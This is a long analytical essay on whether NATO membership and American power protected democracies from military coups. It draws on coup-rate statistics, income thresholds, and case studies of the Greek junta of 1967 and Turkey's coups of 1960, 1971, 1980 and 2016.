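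For the five neutrals the bound is 3/370, or about 0.8 per cent a year, which is ten times the rate observed in the richer NATO members. If the neutrals' true risk had been five times that observed rate, they would have had about 1.5 attempts on average and a better than one in five chance of having none. So NATO could have reduced the risk in Denmark or the Netherlands by a large proportion even though the neutrals had no attempts.

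The rule also understates the uncertainty because it treats each year as an independent trial. A country's institutions change slowly, so 76 years without a coup in Switzerland are not 76 independent pieces of evidence. Coup attempts also tend to recur in the same countries. In Atlan's analysis, 80 per cent of the countries that had one attempt went on to have another.

Adding more countries makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Australia, New Zealand, Costa Rica and India each add 76 years, and Japan adds 74 from 1952, when the American occupation ended. None had a coup attempt. (India's prime minister ruled by emergency decree from 1975 to 1977, but she was already in office and was extending her power.) This brings the total to 748 country-years and lowers the upper bound to 0.4 per cent.

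Three of these five, however, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, had defence treaties with the United States, so they show that a democracy could avoid coups without NATO but not that it could do so without American protection. Costa Rica abolished its army after its 1948 civil war, so it had no army to stage a coup.

India is the strongest counterexample to the view that poor democracies need a Western protector. It was very poor, kept a large army and stayed out of the American alliance system, yet it has had no coup. Neighboring Pakistan, which joined that system in the 1950s, has had several. But India is one country picked for its outcome, and generalizing from it is as misleading as generalizing from Turkey, a NATO member that has had coups.

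Even the combined record of all ten countries is too small to show whether NATO had a modest effect. If a rich democracy had a 0.1 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, the five neutral countries together would average only three attempts in 600 years.

### Did the neutrals have protection too?

Those who credit outside powers with preventing coups can reply that the neutral countries were also tied to the West. Switzerland bordered three NATO members, France, Italy and West Germany. Sweden secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war, and Ireland's economy depended on Britain. A junta in Sweden or Ireland would have needed Western trade and credit as much as one in Denmark, a NATO member, and could have expected a similar response. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Countries Having Experienced at Least one Coup d’État* even lists Sweden as an American client state, a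 government that depends on a stronger power for money, arms or protection.

This is a fair objection to treating the neutrals as a group with no protection. But if Sweden and Switzerland had much the same protection as Denmark without joining NATO, the explanation has to be American power or Western trade, not NATO membership. Both reached well beyond the rich democracies. The same list has coups in Turkey, Portugal, Thailand, South Korea, Pakistan and the Philippines while they were American clients. The list is rough (it omits Laos, where a paratroop captain overthrew a pro-American government in 1960), but nobody disputes that many American clients had coups. If American power protected Sweden, which had no alliance with the United States, but not South Korea, which hosted American troops, something else must explain the difference. Wealth and domestic institutions are the obvious candidates.

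Another problem with the objection is that protection from invasion isn't necessarily protection from coups. American power may well have deterred a Soviet invasion of Sweden, but that doesn't show that Swedish officers stayed loyal because they feared what Washington would do to them. There is no sign that they were considering a coup.

Finland is the hardest of the five to describe as sheltered. It shared a long border with the Soviet Union, and a 1948 treaty tied its defence policy to Moscow's interests. Finnish officers might have feared a Soviet response to a coup, which would also be a form of outside protection, though very different from NATO's. Finland's record is weak evidence on its own, because by the rule of three, 73 years without an attempt are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 4.1 per cent, which is about the world average.

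### The income line

Rich democracies hardly ever fall, whether or not they have allies. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi compared how long democracies lasted at different levels of income. They found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, the year before a coup there. That income was 6,055 dollars in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above this level without falling, while 39 of the 69 democracies below it fell.

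There were no collapses in 736 years of democracy above the line, but by the rule of three the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4 per cent a year, or one collapse every 245 years. Even so, the contrast with the poorer countries is far too large to be due to luck.

Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1980 were well below the line, with roughly half of Argentina's income. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), an earlier article by Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues, estimated that a democracy with an income between 2,000 and 4,000 dollars would last about 33 years on average. Greece and Turkey had about 44 years of democracy between them from joining NATO to the coups of 1967 and 1980. At one collapse every 33 years, we would expect 1.3 collapses from income alone. There were three, in Turkey in 1960 and 1980 and in Greece in 1967, not counting the Turkish intervention of 1971,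 when parliament stayed open.

The difference between three and the predicted 1.3 is too small to show that NATO made things worse. Turkey was also poorer than this range in its early years in the alliance, so the prediction should be somewhat higher. Still, at least before 1980, democracies at this income level did no better in NATO than such countries would be expected to do anywhere.

Most of the 32 rich democracies were members of NATO or had some other defence treaty with the United States, so the effect of income that Przeworski and Limongi found could instead be an effect of American alliances. Rich countries outside NATO and poorer countries inside it can help decide between the two explanations. Switzerland and Sweden, which were rich and outside NATO, had no coups, while Greece and Turkey, which were poorer and inside it, had several. This suggests that the protection came from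 wealth, or from something that usually accompanies it, such as strong institutions.

Italy, Japan and Ireland had no coups while they were still below the line, which Italy and Japan crossed in the 1960s and Ireland in the 1970s. Italy and Japan had American protection in those years and Ireland had no formal ally, so these cases do not support either side.

Later events have weakened the evidence for the income threshold but not eliminated it. Writers usually cite Thailand as the exception. Its army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when Thai income was near or above Argentina's 1975 level, depending on the price series. It did so again in 2014, when Thai income was clearly above that level. Thailand was also a long-standing American ally, so its income and its alliance together did not prevent the coups.

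Przeworski and Limongi's finding is about whether democracies fall, not whether anyone tries to overthrow them. Spain in 1981, a year before it joined NATO, and Turkey in 2016 were both above the income line when officers tried and failed to take power. An income above the line is also little assurance against executive coups or democratic backsliding. Hungary was well above it when its elected government began to weaken the courts and media.

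### Wealth and membership together

The table below sorts countries by wealth and NATO membership. Each country stays in one wealth category throughout, so Italy and Ireland count as rich even in the 1950s and Slovenia counts as poorer even now. The poorer NATO members are Greece, Turkey, Portugal and the 14 former communist states. The rich countries outside NATO are the five European neutrals, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The last cell covers the rest of the world, including dictatorships and a few rich states, because a hand-picked set of poorer democracies such as India and Costa Rica would show only that some poorer democracies survived.

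| | Inside NATO | Outside NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 1 attempt in 956 country-years (0.1% a year) | 0 in 596 (upper bound 0.5% a year) |
| Poorer | 10 in 508 (2.0% a year) | About 480 in about 10,000 (4.8% a year) |

The rows differ much more than the columns do. In the top row, there is no detectable gap between the columns, which is evidence against the strong claim that rich democracies would have had coups without the alliance. A small effect remains possible.

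In the bottom row, NATO's poorer members had less than half the rate of the rest of the world, which seems more favourable to NATO. But their 2 per cent rate averages two very different groups. Greece, Turkey and Portugal had 4.5 attempts per 100 years, and the former communist members have had none in 284 years.

The former communist members have had no coup attempts, which is unusual even by recent standards. Since 2000 there have been 2.9 attempts a year among some 190 states, a risk of about 1.5 per cent a year for the average country. At that rate, the former communist members would have had about four attempts, and the chance of none would have been between 1 and 2 per cent. So something has made them safer than the average country, and NATO membership is one possibility.

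But their neighbours outside the alliance were also fairly safe from coups. Quartz counted only two coup attempts in Eastern Europe between 1950 and 2016. They were the 1991 attempt against Gorbachev and the Ukrainian revolution of 2014, which many people would call an uprising followed by a vote in parliament rather than a coup. Eastern European armies seldom tried to seize power under communism, when their countries belonged to a rival alliance, or in the 1990s before NATO admitted any of them. NATO therefore recruited these members mostly from a region where coups were already rare. Eleven of the 14 also joined the EU within about five years of entering NATO, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the two organisations.

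## Why did NATO membership not prevent the coups in Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1980?

The men who planned the coups in Greece in 1967 and Turkey in 1980 had good reason to expect that their NATO allies would tolerate military rule, and on the whole the allies did. Both countries had joined NATO in 1952, let the United States use bases on their territory and equipped their armies largely with American weapons. Their officers had a great deal to lose from a quarrel with Washington, so fear of the allies' reaction should have deterred them more than officers in most other countries.

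### The warnings in Athens

Greece was due to hold elections on 28 May 1967, and former prime minister George Papandreou's Center Union looked likely to win. Papandreou had resigned in 1965 after a quarrel with King Constantine II over control of the defence ministry. The king and many American diplomats were more afraid of George's son Andreas, who complained that NATO had become an instrument of American policy. Klarevas (2004), in *Were the Eagle and the Phoenix Birds of a Feather?*, describes how the king planned a coup with loyal generals to keep the Papandreous out of power. A group of colonels seized power first, on 21 April.

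The CIA filed 15 reports on the colonels' group, starting in June 1965, almost two years before the coup. By 1966 it had identified Georgios Papadopoulos, the future head of the junta, as a member. The reports stopped about two months before the coup. Some writers suspect that American intelligence officers who sympathised with the colonels kept quiet. Klarevas thinks the gap may have an innocent explanation, because the reports had never come at regular intervals, the colonels may have broken off contact, and Ambassador Phillips Talbot had told his staff to avoid sources who might mistake curiosity about a coup for approval.

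American officials warned prominent Greeks, above all the king and his advisers, against a dictatorship. In January 1967 the CIA's station chief, John Maury, told the head of the royal cabinet that Washington would react very badly to unconstitutional measures. Talbot told the king much the same. But the colonels were planning to act without the king, so warnings to him did little to deter them.

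The warnings were also vague. When Talbot asked for instructions that spring, the State Department told him to oppose a coup as a matter of principle but to stress that the American reaction "cannot be determined in advance". A plotter who heard this would not have known whether Washington would punish a coup.

Greek officers could also guess that the US government would rather the Papandreous stayed out of power. In September 1965 the US embassy's second-in-command advised his superiors that George Papandreou's return to power should be avoided. The embassy later proposed spending 200,000 to 300,000 dollars on secret support for moderate candidates in a few swing districts. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the plan as too risky. Klarevas argues that a government unwilling to interfere even this much in an election would hardly have sponsored a coup.

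That is persuasive about decisions in Washington, but less so about what individual Americans in Athens may have hinted to their contacts. Papadopoulos had reportedly been the liaison officer between the Greek intelligence service and the CIA. Many Greeks remain unconvinced by the declassified record. When the State Department published it in 2002, the newspaper *Eleftherotypia* suspected the Americans were still hiding something, although the censors had removed only 0.04 per cent of the material, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* (2002).

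### Did the colonels use a NATO plan?

The colonels seized Athens with the help of a plan called Prometheus, which set out how the army would take control of the country in an emergency. Maury later described it as "a NATO contingency plan" for war or revolution. Such a plan helps plotters because units already know which buildings to occupy and whom to arrest, and an officer who receives the order can assume that his superiors have approved it. The coup is then more likely to succeed because fewer people have to decide whether to join it.

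Andreas Papandreou claimed that American colonels had revised Prometheus shortly before the coup, changing it from a plan for responding to a communist invasion into one for a purely internal crisis. Klarevas accepts that the plotters probably used a modified version, but nobody has produced proof that Americans helped modify it. So NATO's planning probably made the coup easier, but that doesn't mean anyone in the alliance wanted it. Greek officers might also have carried out the coup without Prometheus. In March 1967 an informant told the embassy that the army's chief of staff was preparing to use another alleged plan for military control, called Ierax 2.

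### The first days

At about five in the morning on 21 April, the king asked the American defence attaché to alert the US Sixth Fleet and have Washington "send your army in", but no troops came. Talbot reported in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State* (1967) that he could see no resistance by early afternoon. The heads of the armed services had joined the coup, and the military leadership was stressing its loyalty to the king and to NATO. In Washington, Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, suggested that the US government should at some point express regret, "even if softly".

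Klarevas defends the US decision not to use force, since force would have violated Greek sovereignty. The United States could instead have announced immediately that it still recognised the legal government, to try to influence officers who had not yet chosen a side. But the service chiefs joined the colonels within hours, so the announcement would have had to come before dawn, when Washington barely knew what was happening.

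The best remaining chance was for the king to refuse to cooperate, and the Americans did not press him to. The next day, Rusk advised that the king should stay in the country and bargain (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece*, 1967). Rusk thought the officers needed him and would make concessions, perhaps over the number of civilians in the cabinet. The king swore in the new government, then attempted a counter-coup in December. The United States did not help him, and he fled to Rome.

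American officials were much harsher in private. Talbot called 21 April the day of "the rape of Greek democracy", and he told the new prime minister how distressed his government was by the army's use of American equipment. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the junta's deputy prime minister that continuing military aid unchanged would be extraordinarily difficult without a timetable for constitutional rule. The colonels could tolerate reprimands as long as most of the aid arrived.

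### The partial arms embargo

Washington suspended military aid three days after the Greek coup. In practice it withheld heavy weapons such as tanks and aircraft but kept sending spare parts and some munitions. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of the National Security Council Review Group Meeting* show that by the autumn of 1969 the United States had delivered equipment worth 100 million dollars as grants and another 47 million in surplus stocks, while withholding 52.6 million. Leaving aside some sales whose value the officials disputed, it had withheld only about a quarter of the total.

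Stuart Rockwell of the State Department told the meeting that the embargo had begun because officials feared that a government that might turn out to be fascist would parade tanks with American flags on them through Athens. They only later came to see the embargo as a way of pushing the junta towards constitutional rule, and Rockwell conceded that it had "not been particularly effective". They had already relaxed it once, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Time's *Greece the Ultimate Symbol* reported that Papadopoulos and his colleagues regarded the return of heavy weapons as the ultimate symbol of acceptance, which suggests that the embargo had at least embarrassed them.

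At the 1969 meeting, officials discussed releasing the remaining weapons step by step in return for reforms. One asked whether the United States could still resume deliveries if the junta refused, and Rockwell saw no reason why it could not. On those terms, the colonels would get the weapons whether or not they reformed, so the offer gave them no reason to reform. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, was more worried about losing Greece. He said he had been horrified to learn that it was the only possible staging site in the Mediterranean for a crisis in the Middle East.

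By July 1970 the administration had decided to resume full shipments. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece* (1970), Secretary of State William Rogers suggested that the junta lift martial law and announce a date for municipal elections in return. He thought these steps would not greatly disturb its "revolution". The concessions were modest, but by deciding to resume shipments first, the administration had given up its main means of obtaining them.

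### Pressure from Europe

The European Community took a firmer line. Six weeks after the coup, the European Parliament (1967) called for the suspension of the Community's association agreement with Greece until democracy returned. The agreement had been in force since 1962, and under it Greece could expect full membership within 22 years (Akıncılar Köseoğlu, *A Comparative Analysis on the EU's Reactions to Military Interventions*). The Community froze the steps toward membership and stopped its loans to Greece. It continued the agreement's "day-to-day management" (discussed in Haritos, 1979, *Le gel de l'accord d'Athènes*), including the tariff cuts already in place.

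The freeze probably did less economic damage than Metinsoy (2009) suggests in *International Context of Democratization*, which argues that it deepened an economic crisis and turned more of the public against the junta. By Metinsoy's own figures, the Community still supplied 47 per cent of Greece's imports and took 48 per cent of its exports in 1972, five years into the freeze. The economy also grew quickly until 1973. The freeze probably did more political damage, because the Community made clear that relations would not improve under military rule. This gave Greek businessmen and conservative politicians who wanted Greece to join the Community a reason to want the colonels gone.

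The junta also lost its place in the Council of Europe, which promotes democracy and human rights and is separate from the Community. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece in September 1967 under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the investigators found that the regime practised torture. On 12 December 1969 Greece announced its withdrawal to avoid a vote on suspending it, though Metinsoy calls this an expulsion. According to *Facing the Greek Junta (1967-1974)*, members of parliament in the two organisations worked together to get sanctions, and the Community borrowed some of its positions from the Council.

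Metinsoy takes the junta's search for new partners as evidence that isolation hurt it. The colonels courted Egypt, Libya and even the Soviet bloc, although they had justified their coup as a defence against communism. This suggests they felt isolated, but none of these governments could easily have replaced the United States, and the colonels did not need a replacement because American arms were still arriving.

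### The argument inside NATO

NATO itself imposed no sanctions on the junta. Denmark tried to put the coup on the agenda of the next NATO ministerial meeting, and later questioned whether Greece was fit to be a member. Papadopoulos responded to Danish criticism in 1970 by announcing that he would postpone further constitutional progress until the dispute was over. Rogers refused to accept any link between the two, although the American ambassador in Athens had warned the State Department a few days earlier that too much pressure would help extremists within the regime.

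Pedaliu writes in *A discordant Note* (2011) that every ally except Portugal found the Greek junta repugnant. NATO was still reluctant to press it, and two successive secretaries-general, Manlio Brosio and Joseph Luns, worked to contain the quarrel. The historian Konstantina Maragkou gives the usual explanation, that the allies thought Greece's position on NATO's south-eastern flank was indispensable. According to Nafpliotis, Britain kept up "good working relations" with the colonels for the sake of Cyprus and trade as well as NATO.

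Punishing the junta was also difficult in practice because, as American officials noted at their 1969 meeting, the other NATO countries gave Greece no military aid. The governments most eager to punish the junta therefore had no weapons to withhold, and the United States, which supplied them, did not want to punish it for long. In 1973 the Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, told a meeting of NATO ministers, without naming Greece, that members had to practise the democracy they preached. Six colleagues supported him, but the meeting's official statement did not mention Greece.

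The main argument for caution was that the colonels might leave NATO if the allies criticised them too much. Van der Stoel doubted this because he thought they were far too afraid of communism to leave. He was probably right, in which case the allies could have pushed harder than they did. Even then, the junta might have chosen to go years without new tanks rather than give up power.

### The collapse over Cyprus

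A military disaster ended the regime. In November 1973 the army crushed a student protest in Athens, killing 24 civilians, and a hardline brigadier, Dimitrios Ioannides, overthrew Papadopoulos. The following July his government backed a coup on Cyprus to unite the island with Greece. Turkey landed troops there on 20 July 1974. Three days later, faced with a choice between a war they were unfit to fight and public humiliation, the Greek commanders handed power to civilian politicians.

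Metinsoy attributes much of the army's weakness to seven years of political quarrels and favouritism in promotions. If so, military rule had damaged the military strength that made the colonels valuable to NATO. The allies had tolerated the junta because they wanted a strong south-eastern flank, but they were left with a Greek army that could not respond to a crisis and two members close to war.

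Foreign pressure may have contributed indirectly, because the junta had little support when the crisis came and civilian politicians could offer Greece a way back into European institutions. But it is hard to argue that sanctions would have brought the regime down in 1974 without the Cyprus crisis. The junta had survived the arms embargo, the freeze and its exit from the Council of Europe for years, and the change of leader in 1973 had made it harsher.

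### What the Turkish generals could expect in 1980

The Turkish army gave its allies more notice. Street fighting between left and right was killing hundreds of people a year, and in December 1979 the army's commanders sent the president a letter demanding that the political parties cooperate to restore order. According to Metinsoy, Western governments were also assured before the coup that the army meant to rule only briefly. If so, the generals had good reason to expect those governments to be patient.

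Events abroad had made Turkey more valuable to the United States. The Iranian revolution of 1979 removed an American ally on Turkey's eastern border, and that December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In March 1980 the United States and Turkey signed a new defence and economic agreement. The generals could also look back at Greece, where the United States had temporarily withheld about a quarter of the colonels' American equipment and then delivered it. When General Kenan Evren took power on 12 September 1980, he promptly announced that Turkey would remain loyal to NATO.

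The United States continued to support Turkey under military rule, providing $2.253 billion in economic and military aid over those years by Metinsoy's figures. The World Bank approved a loan of $304.5 million in April 1981, and the International Monetary Fund provided $75 million in 1983. None of the three made its aid conditional on a return to democracy.

Yet the United States had shown that it could cut off arms to Turkey. Congress imposed an embargo in 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons in Cyprus, and did not lift it until 1978. A Turkish officer could have concluded that the United States would punish Turkey's military for misusing American weapons against a neighbour but not against its own government.

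### The "our boys" remark

Many Turks believe that the United States did more than accept the 1980 coup. They often cite the remark "our boys did it", supposedly made in Washington that night. The journalist Mehmet Ali Birand attributed a version of it to Paul Henze, a former CIA station chief in Ankara who was handling Turkey for the National Security Council at the time. Henze later denied saying it. Metinsoy quotes a second-hand version in which an American official recalled colleagues saying "Boys in Ankara did it", without the "our".

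The wording matters less than both sides assume. "Our boys" could mean agents, or just officers whom the Americans knew and liked. Even the second meaning would be some evidence of how officials received the news, and that fits the aid figures. It would not show that they ordered the coup or helped with it, and there is no good evidence that they did.

NATO soon gained from the 1980 coup in Turkey. Greece had left the alliance's integrated military command in August 1974 in protest at its failure to stop Turkey in Cyprus, and Turkey's elected governments had blocked its return ever since. Evren's government lifted the veto, and Greece rejoined the command on 20 October 1980, less than six weeks after the coup. This gave the allies another reason not to punish the coup, though it does not prove that anyone in Washington wanted one for that purpose.

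### How Europe treated the Turkish generals

European governments were patient at first, and the Community's institutions said they understood the difficulties that had led to the coup and asked for a quick return to democracy. They became more critical in 1981, as refugees and journalists reported torture and mass arrests. The Community then blocked an aid package, and the Council of Europe threatened to expel Turkey. Akıncılar Köseoğlu writes that the Community suspended its association agreement with Turkey in 1982 for five years. This was a lighter penalty than it sounds, because Turkey itself had frozen relations in 1978.

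Metinsoy argues that European pressure persuaded the generals to announce a timetable for elections sooner than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but the generals had promised from the start to give up power, and the army had done so quickly after its earlier interventions. European pressure can reasonably be credited with a somewhat earlier date at most.

The Turkish generals also set the terms on which they gave up power. More than 91 per cent of voters approved their 1982 constitution in a referendum held under military rule. It made Evren president for seven years, gave the junta's members immunity, and strengthened the National Security Council, through which commanders could press their views on elected governments. Metinsoy thinks mild treatment from abroad helped the army keep its good reputation, and with it these privileges, whereas the Greek junta's disgrace made it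 easier for civilians to take control.

But the Cyprus war can explain much of the same difference. In *“Civilianization” in Greece versus “Demilitarization” in Turkey*, Duman and Tsarouhas (2006) point out that the war discredited the Greek army and raised the prestige of the Turkish one. If Greece had won in 1974, years of European disapproval might have done little to weaken its officers. Turkey's army accepted serious limits on its role only after 1999, when the country became a candidate for EU membership.

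### Turkey in 1960 and 1971

The Turkish officers who took power in May 1960 also declared their loyalty to NATO in their first broadcast, and the United States recognised them within days. The European Community froze its talks with Turkey on an association agreement after the coup and the hanging of three politicians in 1961. It resumed them in July 1962, after elections, and the two sides signed the agreement in 1963. Akıncılar Köseoğlu concludes that the Community reacted more strongly to the Greek coup than to the 1960 coup in Turkey. One reason may be that the Turkish officers held elections within a year and a half.

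In 1971 the Turkish commanders forced out the government with a memorandum but left parliament open, so outsiders could more easily avoid calling it a coup. Neither the United States nor the European Community imposed sanctions. The new government soon agreed to ban opium poppy growing, a step the Nixon administration badly wanted.

| Coup | American response | European response | Time until elections or civilian rule |
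|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1960 | Recognition within days | Association talks frozen until 1962 | 17 months |
| Greece, 1967 | Partial arms embargo until 1970 | Association agreement frozen; human rights case and exit from the Council of Europe | 87 months |
| Turkey, 1971 | No sanctions | No sanctions | 31 months |
| Turkey, 1980 | Aid continued | Aid blocked from 1981; threat of expulsion from the Council of Europe | 38 months |

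In all four cases the new rulers kept their country in NATO, and NATO as an organisation did not punish them. By 1980 any officer in the alliance could have noticed this pattern.

### The attempt of 2016

The allies backed the Turkish government much more clearly during the coup attempt of 2016. Soldiers closed the bridges over the Bosphorus at about ten in the evening on 15 July. US Secretary of State John Kerry, who was in Moscow, at first said only that he hoped for stability, peace and continuity. At about two in the morning Turkish time, the White House said that all parties should support the democratically elected government. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, called for respect for Turkey's democratic institutions, and European leaders did the same.

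The White House took four hours to respond in 2016, which was fast compared with 1967, but Turks had already taken the more important steps against the coup. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had called people into the streets in a video call to a television station about half an hour after midnight. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, had also declared his opposition. By the time the White House responded, undecided officers had much more reason to think the coup would fail. Allied support may have discouraged the plotters further, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

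The plotters of Turkey's failed 2016 coup seem to have hoped that NATO allies would tolerate a takeover, as they had before. They forced a newsreader on state television to read a statement promising to honour Turkey's international commitments, much as the officers of 1960 and 1980 had. The presence of American forces did not deter them. Tanker aircraft that refuelled the rebels' fighter jets flew from Incirlik, an air base that Turkey shares with the United States.

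This makes the 2016 coup attempt a poor example of deterrence, even though the allies opposed it. The plotters acted after Turkey had been a member for more than 60 years, and when most Western governments routinely condemned coups. Perhaps they expected the condemnation to fade once they had won, which was not unreasonable after Greece and the earlier Turkish coups.

### Was NATO irrelevant, harmful or helpful?

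The simplest explanation is that the coups arose mostly from domestic quarrels and had little to do with NATO. Ülgül and Demir, for example, trace Turkey's 1960 coup to Prime Minister Adnan Menderes's handling of the army. He filled the top posts with men he trusted but neglected the grievances of lower-ranking officers, who were badly paid, and then ordered troops to suppress demonstrations.

The plotters' repeated declarations of loyalty to NATO suggest that they cared how the allies would react and believed that the allies cared most about which side of the Cold War a country was on. Membership therefore restrained their foreign policy but did not stop them from overthrowing their governments.

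Duman and Tsarouhas argue that NATO membership made the Greek and Turkish armies more professional but also consolidated their political role, preparing the way for the coups in Turkey in 1960 and Greece in 1967. They disagree with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who expected professional armies to stay out of politics. Duman and Tsarouhas quote another writer's remark that most Greek career officers regarded the alliance as "the closest thing to a sacred bond" and anyone who questioned it as a communist or a sympathiser.

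The Greek case suggests how NATO membership could cause a coup. Andreas Papandreou questioned Greece's role in NATO, and his father's party was likely to win the coming election. Officers who identified the alliance with the nation could see that victory as a danger to the country. Membership had given them a motive, as well as better weapons and perhaps a plan, Prometheus.

The timing supports this argument only partly. The Greek army had intervened in politics since 1909, more than 40 years before Greece joined NATO, so the alliance did not start the practice. Turkey fits the argument better, since the republic, founded in 1923, had no coup until 1960, eight years after it joined NATO. But in 1950 Turkey also had its first change of ruling party through an election, which brought in a civilian government that officers disliked. NATO also trained Danish and Dutch officers, and they did not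 seize power. The alliance probably strengthened armies that already saw themselves as guardians of the state, and made them more confident in that role.

Person and McFaul credit collective security with helping democracy to return, which suggests that NATO may at least have shortened military rule. The lengths of the four periods of military rule do not support a simple version of this claim. The Greek junta faced the toughest sanctions but lasted more than twice as long as any of the other regimes. This does not mean that sanctions prolonged its rule, since outsiders were gentler with the Turkish generals partly because the generals promised to leave soon. Portugal's dictatorship also counts against the claim, because it spent its last 25 years inside the alliance.

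The evidence that European institutions shortened military rule is modest, but stronger than the evidence that NATO did. European pressure may have brought forward the Turkish elections of 1983, and it weakened the Greek junta's standing at home. This is compatible with what Duman and Tsarouhas say about NATO, because soldiers and civilians depended on different outsiders. The armies needed American weapons, most of which kept arriving. The Europeans withheld loans, respectability and the prospect of membership, which mattered more to businessmen, politicians and voters than to the officers who commanded the troops.

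## When did the United States protect elected governments, and when did it help to overthrow them?

In April 1961 President Kennedy offered to help Charles de Gaulle against rebellious French generals. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered warships and fuel tankers towards Brazil in case the officers overthrowing President João Goulart needed them. Both governments had come to power lawfully, so a general preference for democracy cannot explain why the United States supported one and worked against the other. The political scientists Carles Boix and Seva Gunitsky have offered broader explanations of how great powers affect the politics of smaller states.

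### Great powers and their clients

Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, argues that great powers strengthen one side inside client states by giving it money, arms or troops. Voters in a democratic great power generally like to see democracy abroad, but an elected government in a client state may abandon the alliance, and a poor democracy may collapse into revolution. A democratic great power with no serious rival can accept these risks, because a revolutionary government would have no other power to turn to. Boix expects one that does have a rival to back dictators in poor countries, where revolution is a real danger, and democrats in richer ones.

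He tested this on sovereign states from the early nineteenth century to 2000. His main regressions relate a country's score on a democracy index, rescaled from 0 to 1, to its income ten years earlier. They use a separate baseline for each country and each year to control for lasting national differences and worldwide shocks. He then divided the period by which kind of power, if any, was dominant. Conservative monarchies dominated until 1848, and alliances cut across ideology from 1849 to 1917. Democracies dominated from 1918 to 1932, rival ideological blocs faced each other from 1933 to 1990, and democracies dominated again after 1990.

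Countries needed a higher income to be democratic after 1945 than before. Between 1850 and 1940, 52 per cent of countries with an income per head above 3,500 dollars (in 1996 prices) were democracies, and above 4,000 dollars at least 86 per cent were. After 1945, democracies were a majority only above 5,500 dollars and reached 80 per cent only at 10,000 dollars or more. Three-quarters of countries above 3,000 dollars were democracies between the wars, compared with fewer than half during the Cold War and about 60 per cent soon after the Soviet collapse.

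Part of this gap reflects a change in which countries existed, since the later group includes oil monarchies and Soviet satellites. Boix's results survive an allowance for oil exports and another for Soviet control, which by itself lowered a country's score by almost 0.2. By his coefficients, a country with an income of 12,000 dollars would score about 0.43 higher a decade later than one with 1,000 dollars under a democratic order, but only 0.26 higher during the Cold War. (His own summary gives a wider gap, 0.5 against 0.15.)

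Boix's separate estimates for democratic breakdowns matter more for coups. Income protected existing democracies almost as well during the Cold War (a coefficient of 0.055) as under a democratic order (0.060). The Cold War mainly held back new democracies, for which the coefficient fell from 0.096 to 0.043. His data therefore give little reason to think that rich democracies needed a friendly international order to survive. Someone who credits American power could reply that the United States was strong in both periods. The coefficient for breakdowns was only 0.024 between 1849 and 1917, when no great power sponsored democracy, but the difference is not statistically significant.

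Boix also estimated the effect of an alliance with the United States. Outside the Cold War, democracy was less likely to weaken in American allies than in other countries, with a coefficient of 0.074. During the Cold War the coefficient was 0.120 lower, at −0.046, so allies did slightly worse than other countries, or perhaps no differently. This is an average across countries as different as Norway and Guatemala, so it cannot show what the alliance did for Western Europe.

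### Sudden changes in power

*From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) describes three ways a form of government can spread during hegemonic shocks, which are abrupt changes in the strength of leading states. A state that rises quickly can impose its form of government by force (coercion) or win over foreign governments and parties with trade and money (inducement). Other countries may also copy it because its success seems to show that its system works (emulation).

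He measured each leading state's share of the great powers' combined strength and compared yearly changes in that share with democracy scores around the world from 1900 to 2000. Scores tended to rise the year after the American share rose, and they tended to fall when the Soviet share rose. According to the article's online appendix, *Robustness Checks*, the American result holds in five of six models when GDP replaces the original measure of power. The result for Nazi Germany is less secure because it uses only about 500 observations and is not statistically significant in one version of the test.

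The average effect was also small. If the models measure shares as fractions of one, as seems likely, a ten-percentage-point rise in the American share in one year was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point on a 21-point democracy scale. Gunitsky's theory is better suited to explaining bursts of change after a world war than the risk in an ordinary year.

In a roundtable on *Aftershocks*, the book in which Gunitsky developed the theory, Kyle Lascurettes argued that the theory may have cause and effect backwards for the end of the Cold War (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*). By Gunitsky's own measure, the Soviet Union was still stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s and lost most of its strength between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall. Gunitsky agreed that Soviet reforms caused the shock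 but replied that it affected other countries in much the same way as earlier shocks had.

Other researchers dispute how much countries learn from one another. In *Diffusion or Confusion?*, Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016) argue that economic and political shocks bring down dictatorships in clusters, and that neighbours' example matters only after a dictatorship has fallen. In *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, Gunitsky (2018) sorts thirteen waves of regime change by origin and traces some of them to links between countries rather than to a change in the leading power.

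Lascurettes also complained that the theory does not explain why a leading state promotes its own system at some times and not at others. Gunitsky suggested that this depends on how constrained and how threatened the state is. The United States did little to promote its system in Europe after 1918, when it had limited freedom of action there and faced no great threat, but did a great deal after 1945, when it had more freedom and a dangerous rival. This is a reasonable account of how active Washington was, but it does not explain which side Washington took, because a threatened power may support a coup as easily as oppose one.

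### Europe without a protector

No outside power defended European democracies between the world wars. Britain, France and the United States had just won the First World War and were the strongest states in the world, and Boix classifies the international order from 1918 to 1932 as democratic. Yet in those years Bulgaria, Spain, Albania, Greece, Poland and Yugoslavia all had successful coups.

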